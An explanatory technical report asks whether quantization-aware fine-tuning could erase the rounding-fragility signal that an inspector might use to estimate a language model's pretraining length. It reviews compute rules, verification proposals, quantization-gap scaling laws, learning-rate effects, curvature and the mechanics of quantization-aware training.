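# Can quantization-aware fine-tuning hide how long a language model was pretrained?

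## Training length, rounding, and what an inspector wants to know

A large language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set them mostly in pretraining, an expensive first stage in which the model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and each batch of text shifts the weights towards better predictions of the next token. Many developers then compress the model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values so that it takes up, for example, 4 bits of memory instead of 16. Models that read very many tokens for their size tend to lose more accuracy in the rounding, so an outsider might be able to infer something about the length of pretraining from the size of the loss. Many developers add a further step, quantization-aware fine-tuning, because it makes small models better. It repairs much of the lost accuracy with little extra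 computing, but it may also remove the evidence of how long the model was pretrained.

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 1.5 trillion tokens. An inspector, meaning anyone who must judge from the finished weights how much training a model received, wants to check this claim. The size of the weight file doesn't help, because a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) fills 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens or 15 trillion.

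### Why the number of tokens matters

Rules on AI often turn on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise, and the provider takes on extra duties of testing and reporting. For most language models a short formula gives the figure:

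C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the 6 as follows. Running the model forward over one token costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much again, so four. They compared the rule with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and got 3.8 × 10^25 operations against 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

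For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Anyone with the model file can count N. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters, which the architecture also fixes. With N known, a claim about compute is in effect a claim about D. A developer who declared 1.5 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model would cut its apparent compute tenfold, and an inspector could not tell from the architecture that the figure was false.

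D counts all tokens processed, including repeats. Under the convention in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a token processed in two passes over the data counts twice, so training on a corpus of 5 trillion tokens three times makes D 15 trillion. Reinforcement learning after pretraining has to be counted separately, because the model also uses compute to generate its own text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) separates the two, and the question here concerns pretraining.

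The token-to-parameter ratio, D/N, is 1,875 in the example, or about 1,900. The usual reference point, from the Chinchilla model of 2022, is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss (the model's average prediction error) for a fixed amount of training compute. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) calls models trained well past that point "overtrained". The term isn't a criticism, because a developer who expects to serve a model to many users has good reason to spend more on training a small model and save on every later use.

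Developers have moved a long way in that direction, and high ratios of training tokens to parameters are now normal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3, from 2020, at 1.7 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 at 143 and 286, and Llama 3 8B at 1,875. From LLaMA 1 to Llama 3, the parameter count hardly changed, while compute by the 6ND rule rose about seventeenfold. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a check of 257 base models against their developers' documents. The median dense model was trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. An inspector would therefore learn almost nothing from hearing only that a 7-billion-parameter model was overtrained, and would find it more useful to know whether the ratio was 200 or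 2,000.

Public statements do not always establish how long a model was pretrained. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) lists about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-8B and "up to" 18 trillion for two Qwen 2.5 models, but the count for Mistral-7B is undisclosed.

There are serious doubts about how much total training compute matters. An 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays the criticism that the threshold has lost its meaning because strong reasoning models now take so much less compute than their predecessors. The post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that total training operations are too coarse a measure to catch covert development. These doubts bear on how much weight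 a rule should put on compute, but as long as some rules use it, somebody has to be able to check the number.

### Where verification proposals look for evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of AI hardware are accurate, and finding undeclared ones. The inspector's problem is the first, because the developer has declared the training run but may have described it inaccurately. They set out six sources of assurance: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They do not include estimating the length of a run from the finished weights. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements,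 and this method is missing there too. For audits of declared training runs, they list two measures: cryptographic proof of training and re-running declared workloads.

The technical proposals rely mostly on records made during training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set the pattern. Firmware on each AI chip copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact content could produce. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Inspectors later examine a sample of chips, ask for the transcript that belongs to each hash, and retrain part of the run to check that the transcript leads to those weights. The weights serve as a checksum in this design. Shavit describes the fragment of weights from a single chip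 as "useless" to the inspector on its own, because it is evidence only when the inspector can compare it with a transcript.

Several groups have since tried to make such transcripts easier to keep or harder to fake. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) take a small fingerprint of the weights at every update, chain the fingerprints into a signed log, and replay a few randomly chosen updates. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by a factor of at most 1.19. Under *SciCheck* (2026), researchers commit to hashes of their checkpoints after each epoch, and a checker re-runs randomly chosen segments of training. With *OPEN-1B* (2026), the company Gensyn released a model's data, code and every checkpoint, so that anyone can repeat any training step and get a bit-for-bit identical result. For developers who want to keep all of that secret, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a zero-knowledge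 proof, a cryptographic argument that lets an auditor confirm a claim about a committed checkpoint without seeing the weights or the data.

A second family of proposals relies on records of hardware activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activity and inspectors re-run part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator must later produce declared workloads that match that traffic.

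These methods would give much stronger evidence than any guess from finished weights, but they require either preparation before the training run or the developer's cooperation after it. A downloaded model may come with neither, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats a warning that people can strip or forge the provenance data of open-weight models.

Today a regulator can check a developer's reported figures against each other. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the training compute given by the 6ND rule with a second estimate based on the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The two normally agree to within a factor of two, so a gap of more than a factor of ten would point to non-compliance. But both figures come from the developer's own documents, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing them would not detect fraudulent reporting. A developer who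 understated the tokens and the chip-hours in the same proportion would pass. Evidence from the weights, if it worked, would be valuable because it does not depend on the developer's documents.

A method for estimating training length would not have to be very precise. Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the threshold, and treats smaller overruns as possibly tolerable to a regulator. A method that could reliably tell 1.5 trillion tokens from 15 trillion would already be useful.

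Some evidence suggests that a model's weights contain information about how long it was trained. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) reviews work on "model zoos", large families of networks that researchers train under recorded conditions. In these families, learned summaries of the weights predict how many passes over the data a network has had. But an inspector with one large language model from an unfamiliar developer rarely has a family of closely related models to compare it with. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of text types in the training data of two small language models, BERT and GPT-2-Small, from their weights. Its accuracy holds up across training stages, which suits that purpose, but the method does not measure the amount of training.

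Liu and Sharma raise a more basic difficulty with statistical evidence. Tests can find evidence that a model was trained on the data its developer declared, in roughly the declared order, but the developer may also have trained it on other data. An inspector who suspects an understated token count needs to detect that undeclared data, so a useful signal would have to grow with the total number of training tokens.

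### How rounding works

The candidate signal comes from rounding. For example, four made-up weights, 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04, might each be stored in 4 bits. Four bits can encode 16 values, but a common scheme uses only the 15 whole numbers from −7 to 7, to keep the grid symmetric around zero. The scheme scales this grid so that the largest weight, 0.70, lands on 7. The distance between neighbouring grid values, the grid step s, is then 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Quantization divides each weight by s and stores the nearest whole number. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored number by s.

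| Weight | Weight ÷ s | Stored integer | Rounded weight | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

No error here can exceed s/2, or 0.05, because a weight further than that from one grid value is closer to the next. (Some formats choose a smaller scale and cut off the largest weights, and the bound fails for those few weights.) The midpoint between two grid values is the rounding threshold. The last weight in the table is close to the threshold at −0.05, and had it been −0.06, it would have rounded to −0.10 instead of zero. A weight's position in its cell, written θ, is its signed distance from the nearest grid value divided by s, which is always between −1/2 and 1/2. For the four weights, θ is 0, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4. θ can't be recovered from the stored integers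 alone, but anyone who has both the original weights and the scale can compute it.

Fewer bits mean a coarser grid. For the same four weights, the step grows to about 0.23 with 3 bits, where the integers run from −3 to 3, and shrinks to about 0.0055 with 8 bits, where they run from −127 to 127.

One large weight can make rounding less accurate for the weights that share its scale. If we add a fifth weight of 2.10 to the four, still at 4 bits, s triples to 0.30. Now 0.70 rounds to 0.60, and 0.12 and −0.04 both round to zero. Practical formats limit this error by dividing a weight matrix into groups, often of 32 or 128 weights, each with its own scale. This takes a little more memory, since one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. A format consists of the bit width, the grouping and the rule for choosing scales, and the same model has different rounding errors in each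 format.

Post-training quantization (PTQ) is rounding of this kind applied to a finished model, with no retraining. The quantization gap, δ, is the loss of the rounded model minus the loss of the unrounded model. An inspector with the full-precision weights can measure it alone by rounding a copy, running both versions on the same text and subtracting the losses. The gap is of interest because Kumar and colleagues found that it grows with the number of training tokens when model size is fixed.

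In quantization-aware training (QAT), the model's forward pass uses the rounded weights, so the model adapts to the rounding. The format that a run simulates is its target format. Kumar and colleagues describe QAT as what practitioners turn to when PTQ degrades a model too much, and it need not cover all of pretraining. Quantization-aware fine-tuning is a short period of QAT on an already pretrained model. A developer who isn't trying to hide anything has good reason to use it on an overtrained model, because PTQ tends to harm such models most.

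The inspector then receives a model already adapted to the test that might have shown how long it was pretrained. Does quantization-aware fine-tuning remove the evidence of long pretraining, and does it leave evidence that it was used?

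## Why long pretraining can make a model more fragile when rounded

How much quantization-aware fine-tuning can hide depends on how strongly the quantization gap reflects pretraining length. In November 2024, two groups published formulas linking the gap to the number of training tokens, and one group proposed using it to judge how thoroughly a model had been trained. A third group later found that much of the pattern may come from the learning rate, which both earlier studies had let vary along with the number of tokens.

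### Two formulas for the gap

Kumar and colleagues pretrained 465 small language models, most of them to study training in low precision. Their formula for PTQ comes from the models trained at 16 bits. These had 30, 60, 110 or 220 million parameters (leaving out the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors) and read between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens, which took the ratio D/N to nearly 1,000 at the top end. The researchers then rounded the weights with GPTQ, a widely used PTQ method that relies on a sample of text to decide how to round, and measured the gap at several bit widths. This formula fitted the results:

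δ = C × (D^γD / N^γN) × exp(−P / γpost)

P is the number of bits left after rounding. The fitted constants are C = 0.0598, γD = 0.5068, γN = 0.3439 and γpost = 0.5907. For readability, the printed formula omits the fit's offset inside the exponential. This offset multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so it cancels in any comparison between two models.

The exponent on D is close to one half, so the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Ten times the tokens multiplies the gap by 10^0.5068, or about 3.2. N is in the denominator because larger models have smaller gaps, and ten times the parameters on the same data divides the gap by about 2.2. Bit width matters most because it is in the exponential, where removing one bit multiplies the gap by e^(1/0.5907), or about 5.4. The exponents on D and N differ, so the gap depends only approximately on the ratio D/N.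 If one model has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens of another, the ratio is the same, but the formula gives the larger model a gap about 1.5 times as big.

The formula accounts for 97% of the variance in the measurements used to set its constants. Kumar and colleagues got the same form with slightly different constants when they replaced GPTQ with AWQ, another popular method, or with plain rounding to the nearest value. They stress the trend rather than the constants, which depend on architecture and data. One consequence is that more pretraining eventually harms a model that will later be rounded, because the gap grows faster than the ordinary loss falls. They expect this to become noticeable at around 5 bits for models with ratios far above 1,000.

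Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, worked with existing models. Pythia is a suite of open models whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training. The group took six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and 20 checkpoints of each, stopping at about 206 billion tokens because Pythia starts to repeat its data there. They rounded every checkpoint to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the gap on 1,000 web texts. Looking at tokens alone, they found that the gap grew as D^0.5316, or about 3.4 times for ten times the tokens. Their joint formula is

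δ = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

This formula uses a power law in bit width, whereas Kumar and colleagues use an exponential, but the two behave similarly between 3 and 4 bits.

| Change | Gap by Kumar and colleagues' formula | Gap by Ouyang and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the tokens | × 3.2 | × 3.4 |
| Ten times the parameters | ÷ 2.2 | ÷ 1.7 |
| 3 bits instead of 4 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |

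The two studies' results on tokens are close given their different models, data and size ranges, and this made the trend look like a general fact about language models.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested using the formula in reverse, to estimate how far a model's training has gone from the size of its gap. On their account, a model that loses almost nothing at low bit widths is probably undertrained. A 4-bit gap of 0.2 cuts the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 18% on (geometric) average. They estimated that reaching this gap would take 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 4.5 trillion for 7 billion and 17 trillion for 70 billion, all far beyond the 206 billion tokens in their data. They also warned that models trained in several stages, as most current models are, might behave differently.

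This is close to the test an inspector would want, but the gap grows roughly as the square root of the token count D, so an error in the gap is roughly squared in the estimate of D. If the gap is off by a factor of 2, the estimate is off by a factor of 2^(1/0.5068), or about 4. To tell 1.5 trillion tokens from 15 trillion, the inspector needs the combined effect of everything else that influences the gap to stay well within a factor of 3.

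### The learning rate as a confounder

Each batch of training text gives a direction to move the weights, and the learning rate sets how far they move. Developers nearly always lower the learning rate before the end of training, because smaller steps let the loss settle at a lower value. Under a cosine schedule, the rate falls along a smooth curve over the whole run. Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, it rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only in a short cooldown at the end.

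Neither of the 2024 studies separated the effect of the learning-rate schedule from the effect of training on more tokens. Kumar and colleagues used a cosine schedule in their main runs and tested one alternative, a linear decay, only on the 30-million-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues took their checkpoints from partway through single runs, so a later checkpoint had seen more tokens and also had a lower learning rate.

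Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed the gap through the training of six families of open models. The largest had 32 billion parameters and the longest run covered 15 trillion tokens. They rounded hundreds of checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits, again mostly with GPTQ. (They report the gap as a fraction of the unrounded loss. That fraction creeps up when the loss falls, but this can't account for the jumps that they found.)

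SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 11 trillion tokens, is the clearest case because it used a WSD schedule. Its gap rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed nearly flat up to about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It should have roughly tripled between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens according to Kumar and colleagues' formula. When the learning rate began to fall, the gap rose sharply, far above any earlier level, while the unrounded model's loss improved. The OpenSci models, with 1.3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The OLMo2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, had a long cosine phase followed by a short, steep linear decay. Their gap rose slowly during the cosine phase and sharply during the linear decay.

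Some runs were less orderly. The gap for Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose sharply after a brief spike in the unrounded model's validation loss (its loss on text kept out of training), for reasons the researchers could not identify. Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, had very large and erratic gaps from the beginning, perhaps because of numerical problems. In both models, the gap still increased as the learning rate fell. But because Apertus is the 15-trillion-token run, the evidence is noisiest at the longest training lengths.

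Open models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a model with 160 million parameters under controlled conditions. They kept the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and branched off separate cooldowns at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion, producing finished models whose training lengths varied by a factor of about eight. The gap rose slightly during the constant phase and spiked in every cooldown, but after cooldown all the models had comparable gaps. Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts that the gap would be 2.9 times as large for the longest-trained model as for the shortest-trained one.

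They then repeated the earlier experiment, training models of 70 and 160 million parameters on different token budgets under both schedules. With cosine, the gap grew with the number of tokens, as Kumar and colleagues had reported. With WSD, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and didn't grow at 160 million. The WSD models could also reach a lower validation loss, so learning less can't explain why rounding damaged them less.

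A higher peak learning rate also left a smaller gap when everything else was fixed. In one pair of runs, with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003, the unrounded models were about equally good, but the model trained with the higher peak lost less when rounded. The pattern held for OLMo2-7B, trained for 250 billion tokens at four different rates and then for another 50 billion while the learning rate decayed. Stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, reduced the gap too, but by less.

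### What happens to the gap after pretraining

An inspector usually gets the released model, which has been through several more training stages since pretraining. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured SmolLM3's 3-bit gap after each stage. Training on long documents noticeably lowered the gap, then a "mid-training" stage meant to teach general reasoning made it much larger. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers lowered it again, as did preference optimization, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The gap therefore rose and fell although the number of pretraining tokens stayed the same.

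In the last step, SmolLM3's developers averaged the weights of two models, 90% from the preference-optimized model and 10% from a mid-training checkpoint, and released the result. It lost less in rounding than either model. OLMo2's developers had earlier averaged models trained on different data in the final phase (a "model soup"), and that average also lost less in rounding than any of the models that went into it.

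Averaging checkpoints from a single run has a similar effect. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained their 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and averaged the last five checkpoints, taken 500 steps apart. The averaged model was worse than models trained with a cooldown at full precision, but better than all of them at 3 bits. Developers average weights simply to get better models, and they have no reason to base that choice on how long they trained.

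### Replications in 2026

Later work supports the view that the learning rate matters, but it also gives some reason to think training length has its own effect.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) try to explain why heavily pretrained models forget more during fine-tuning. They added small random noise to the weights of five models at successive checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. In both models with a WSD schedule, SmolLM3 and Apertus, this sensitivity was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. The Apertus result is useful because its curve was clean, whereas the model's GPTQ results were messy. The developers chose when to lower the rate, so the timing of the rise suggests that lowering it made the models more sensitive, but Rofin and colleagues concede that their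 evidence is correlational.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closest to a reply from the other side, since they share a senior author with Kumar and colleagues. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens and found that rounding to 4 bits did much more damage at the high end of that range. Most of these runs used a cosine schedule, where everyone agrees that the gap grows. But the standard models were also most fragile at the largest token budgets in a WSD series with a cooldown over the last 10% of training.

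That does not fit easily with the flat result at 160 million parameters. The experiments differ in at least two ways that could matter. Watts and colleagues trained on up to 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with 625 for Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' model. Watts and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for the lowest pretraining loss. For their 192-billion-token cosine runs, this gave a peak of about 0.0003, a tenth of the other group's 0.003, and both groups find that lower peaks make models more fragile. Training length may also have its own effect that appears only at high token-to-parameter ratios or low learning rates. Nobody seems to have separated these possibilities by training several model sizes on several token budgets with the same peak learning rate and cooldown.

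The evidence so far supports a narrower form of the 2024 claim. Under cosine schedules, longer training is associated with a larger gap. Kumar and colleagues found this, and both Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues and Watts and colleagues reproduced it in their own models. The reason might be that a cosine run ten times longer also spends ten times as many steps at very low learning rates. The idea that the number of tokens alone determines the size of the gap, whatever the schedule, has not held up.

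### Curvature: why the same rounding error can cost more

All of this makes more sense with a short calculation. Write w for the list of trained weights and e for the list of rounding errors, so that the rounded model has weights w + e. If the errors are small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives its loss:

L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives, whose entry Hij gives the change in the slope for weight i when weight j moves. Near a minimum the slope is about zero, which leaves only the last term:

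δ ≈ ½ Σi Σj Hij ei ej

Suppose now that a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, so that its position θ is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and that the positions of different weights are independent. The rounding error is −sθ, where s is the grid step. The average of θ² over that range is 1/12, so the average of ei² is s²/12. For two different weights, the average of ei × ej is zero, because each error is as often positive as negative and neither depends on the other. Only the diagonal entries of H remain:

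δ ≈ ½ × (s²/12) × Σi Hii = (s²/24) × Tr(H)

Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of those diagonal entries and measures the total curvature of the loss around the trained weights. In a format where each group of weights has its own step, each group contributes its own s²/24 times its share of the trace. (The gradient term averages to zero even if the model is not quite at a minimum, again because the errors are as often positive as negative.)

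A model in a narrow valley therefore loses more from the same rounding than a model in a wide one. The formula does not include the training length D, so training length can change the gap only by changing the curvature, or by changing the range of the weights, which changes the step s.

The formula also predicts the effect of removing a bit. On the symmetric grid from the earlier worked example, the step is the largest weight divided by 7 at 4 bits and by 3 at 3 bits, so s² grows by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. The two fitted laws gave factors of 5.4 and 4.9. This suggests that the explanation is roughly right, but the evidence is weak because GPTQ doesn't satisfy the assumptions and often runs on a slightly different grid.

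The learning rate limits how sharply curved a valley training can stay in, as an example with a single weight shows. Let the loss be ½hw², a valley with curvature h. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes the weight from w to w − ηhw, which is (1 − ηh)w. If ηh is greater than 2, every step takes the weight further from the bottom, so training can't stay in a valley with curvature above 2/η. In many neural networks, curvature rises during training until it reaches this limit and then stays near it, which is called the edge of stability. When the developer lowers η to a tenth, the limit rises tenfold and the model can move into much narrower valleys. Language models train on random batches with optimizers that adapt the step for each weight, so the exact limit is different, and Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that these models follow the same dynamics. Still,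 *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that a version of curvature adjusted for the optimizer sits at the stability limit while the learning rate is constant and rises as the rate decays. It also finds rising curvature in large-scale training.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the trace in their 160-million-parameter runs. They used Hutchinson's method, which multiplies the Hessian by random lists of +1 and −1 without writing out its 160 million rows. The trace was steady at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly in each cooldown, much like the gap. Higher peak learning rates gave smaller traces. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the trace by the same method. Rofin and colleagues list that paper among the studies in which a falling learning rate took models into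 regions of higher curvature.

Another measurement by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues helps separate the effect of curvature from that of distance. When they trained with lower peak learning rates, rounding moved the weights less but increased the loss more, which can happen only if the loss curves more sharply around the trained weights.

Ouyang and colleagues explained the growing gap differently. They saw that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, and suggested that rounding pushes a late model's weights outside the narrow range they have recently occupied. A falling learning rate would produce the same pattern of weight changes, because it makes every update smaller. Kumar and colleagues had also proposed rising curvature, in an appendix they label speculative. They suggested there that a model may also build its late-learned features on earlier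 ones, so that damage to the early ones spreads.

### Where GPTQ departs from the simple formula

The calculation describes rounding each weight independently to the nearest grid value, but nearly all the measurements above come from GPTQ. GPTQ is designed to keep each layer's output, rather than each weight, close to the original on a sample of calibration text. It rounds some of a layer's weights, adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, and repeats until all are rounded. The errors are therefore far from independent, and some are larger than half a grid step.

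An example with two weights shows how much this can help. Suppose both diagonal entries of H are 1, both off-diagonal entries are 0.9, and each rounding error has size a. If the errors have the same sign, the loss increases by ½ × (1 + 1 + 1.8)a² = 1.9a². If they have opposite signs, it increases by ½ × (1 + 1 − 1.8)a² = 0.1a². Independent rounding is equally likely to produce either case, so the average increase is 1.0a², which matches the estimate from the trace. A method that can make the errors cancel increases the loss by only a tenth of that average. For GPTQ, s²/24 times the trace will therefore often be too high, by an amount that depends on the off-diagonal entries.

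The Taylor expansion becomes unreliable when rounding errors are large, as they are at 2 or 3 bits. Watts and colleagues compared the quadratic estimate with the true loss for the weight changes made by fine-tuning. The estimate was mostly too high, and its error grew with longer pretraining. They did not run this check for rounding errors, but if the same pattern holds, curvature would overstate the fragility of long-trained models, which are the ones an inspector cares about.

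*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares pretrained models with randomly initialized ones whose weights have closely matched rounding errors. In the pretrained models, the resulting error in the internal activations grows much more slowly from layer to layer, and what reaches the output is mostly a rotation that has little effect on the top-ranked tokens. So pretraining also builds in some tolerance to rounding, which a single number for curvature doesn't show. The gap is what remains after this tolerance has reduced the effect of rounding.

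*Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reports that the choice of scale also strongly affects how well GPTQ does at low bit widths. This is less of a problem for an inspector than the learning rate, because the inspector does the rounding and can use the same settings for every model. Rounding to the nearest value would be the natural choice, since it needs no calibration text and comes closest to the formula. But gaps from different papers are not safe to compare, because their scales and calibration texts differ.

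### Could an inspector estimate training length from the gap?

The gap is most useful for comparing models trained with the same recipe. If a developer trains two models of the same size with the same kind of cosine schedule and the same later stages, and one has three times the gap of the other, the model with the larger gap was very likely trained for much longer.

An inspector who has only one model from an unfamiliar developer is in a much weaker position. Watts and colleagues mainly study an optimizer called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low under small disturbances. At the highest token budgets, models trained with SAM had a third to a half of the usual 4-bit gap. Using the exponent in Kumar and colleagues' formula, an inspector who didn't know about SAM would underestimate the number of tokens by a factor of four to nine. The upper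 end of that range is nearly the difference between 1.5 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and a developer might choose SAM just to get a better model. Watts and colleagues also used SAM only for a final 50 billion tokens on OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion. That model lost 40% less benchmark performance under 4-bit rounding than a version trained with the ordinary optimizer, although the two scored almost the same before rounding.

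An inspector can also mistake a short training run for a long one. In the 160-million-parameter experiment, the model trained on 12 billion tokens was about as fragile as the one trained on 100 billion, so an inspector who judged by fragility would have accused an honest developer.

Nobody appears to have tested the gap as a blind estimate of training length. Ouyang and colleagues compared predicted and actual gaps for Llama and Qwen models, but they had fitted the formula to those same families. A fair test would estimate token counts for models from developers not represented in the fit, then compare the estimates with the known counts. The results on learning rates suggest that the estimates would often be off by more than a factor of ten, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

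An inspector who knew the learning-rate schedule, peak learning rate, optimizer and later training stages could train small models the same way and see what gap to expect. But those details come from the developer, whose claims the inspector is trying to check. So the gap is only modestly useful, as a warning sign. A large gap in a model that supposedly had short training is a reason to ask for the training records. A small gap does not establish that training was short, since SmolLM3's gap stayed small through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate.

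## How quantization-aware training repairs the loss

Quantization-aware training directly optimizes the loss of the rounded model, which gives an inspector another reason to distrust a small gap. It can lower that loss in several ways, some of which don't change the curvature that made the model fragile. Researchers still disagree about which of these ways contributes most to the reduction.

### One training step

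QAT keeps two versions of each weight. The latent weight is an ordinary high-precision number, and the rounded weight is the grid value nearest to it. A training step runs as follows:

1. Round every latent weight to the target format.
2. Run the model on a batch of text with the rounded weights and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the rounded weights.
4. Move the latent weights against that gradient, as if no rounding had taken place.

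With Q for rounding, w for the latent weights and η for the learning rate, plain gradient descent gives:

w ← w − η ∇L(Q(w))

Step 4 is an approximation. As a latent weight grows, its rounded value changes like a staircase, staying constant within each cell and jumping at each threshold. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient for the latent weight would be zero and training would never change the weight. The straight-through estimator replaces this slope with 1. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version, in which the slope is 1 inside the range of the grid and 0 outside it.

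Most updates are much smaller than a grid step and don't change the rounded model. They accumulate in the latent weight until it crosses a threshold, and then the rounded weight changes by a full step. When training ends, the developer rounds the latent weights one last time and deploys the result.

### One weight crossing back and forth

Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, illustrate the process with a model that has a single weight. The input is 1, the target output is 0.75, and the weight must round to 0 or 1, so the threshold is at 0.5. The loss is ½(Q(w) − 0.75)², and its gradient at the rounded weight is Q(w) − 0.75. This can take only two values, −0.75 when the weight rounds to 0 and +0.25 when it rounds to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting point of 0.410, the first updates are:

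| Update | Latent weight | Rounded weight | Gradient | New latent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.535 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.485 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.560 |

From the second update on, the weight repeats a cycle of four updates. The gradient pushes the weight up when it is below the threshold of 0.5, because the output is too low, and down when it is above, because the output is too high. The gradient doesn't shrink as the weight nears 0.5, so the weight never settles. In each cycle the rounded weight is 1 for three updates and 0 for one, so it averages exactly 0.75. Nagel and colleagues give the general ratio as s/d − 1, where s is the grid spacing and d is the distance from the ideal weight to its nearest grid value, which here gives 1/0.25 − 1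 = 3. They also show that a lower learning rate makes the swings smaller but no less frequent.

QAT doesn't help in this example. Ordinary training would take the weight to 0.75, which rounds to 1, the better of the two values. Under QAT, the rounded weight keeps switching between 1 and 0. The loss is nine times as high at 0 as at 1, and a run could end with the weight at 0.

The benefit appears when several weights contribute to the same output. Suppose a hypothetical model adds two weights, the target is 0.8, and ordinary training has set the weights to 0.45 and 0.35. The unrounded loss is zero, but both weights round to 0, so the rounded loss is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. In one QAT update with a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient is −0.8 for both weights, so they move to 0.53 and 0.43, which round to 1 and 0. The rounded output is now 1 and the loss is 0.02. Rounding the original weights to their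 nearest values could not produce this combination, because each weight is rounded without accounting for the other's error.

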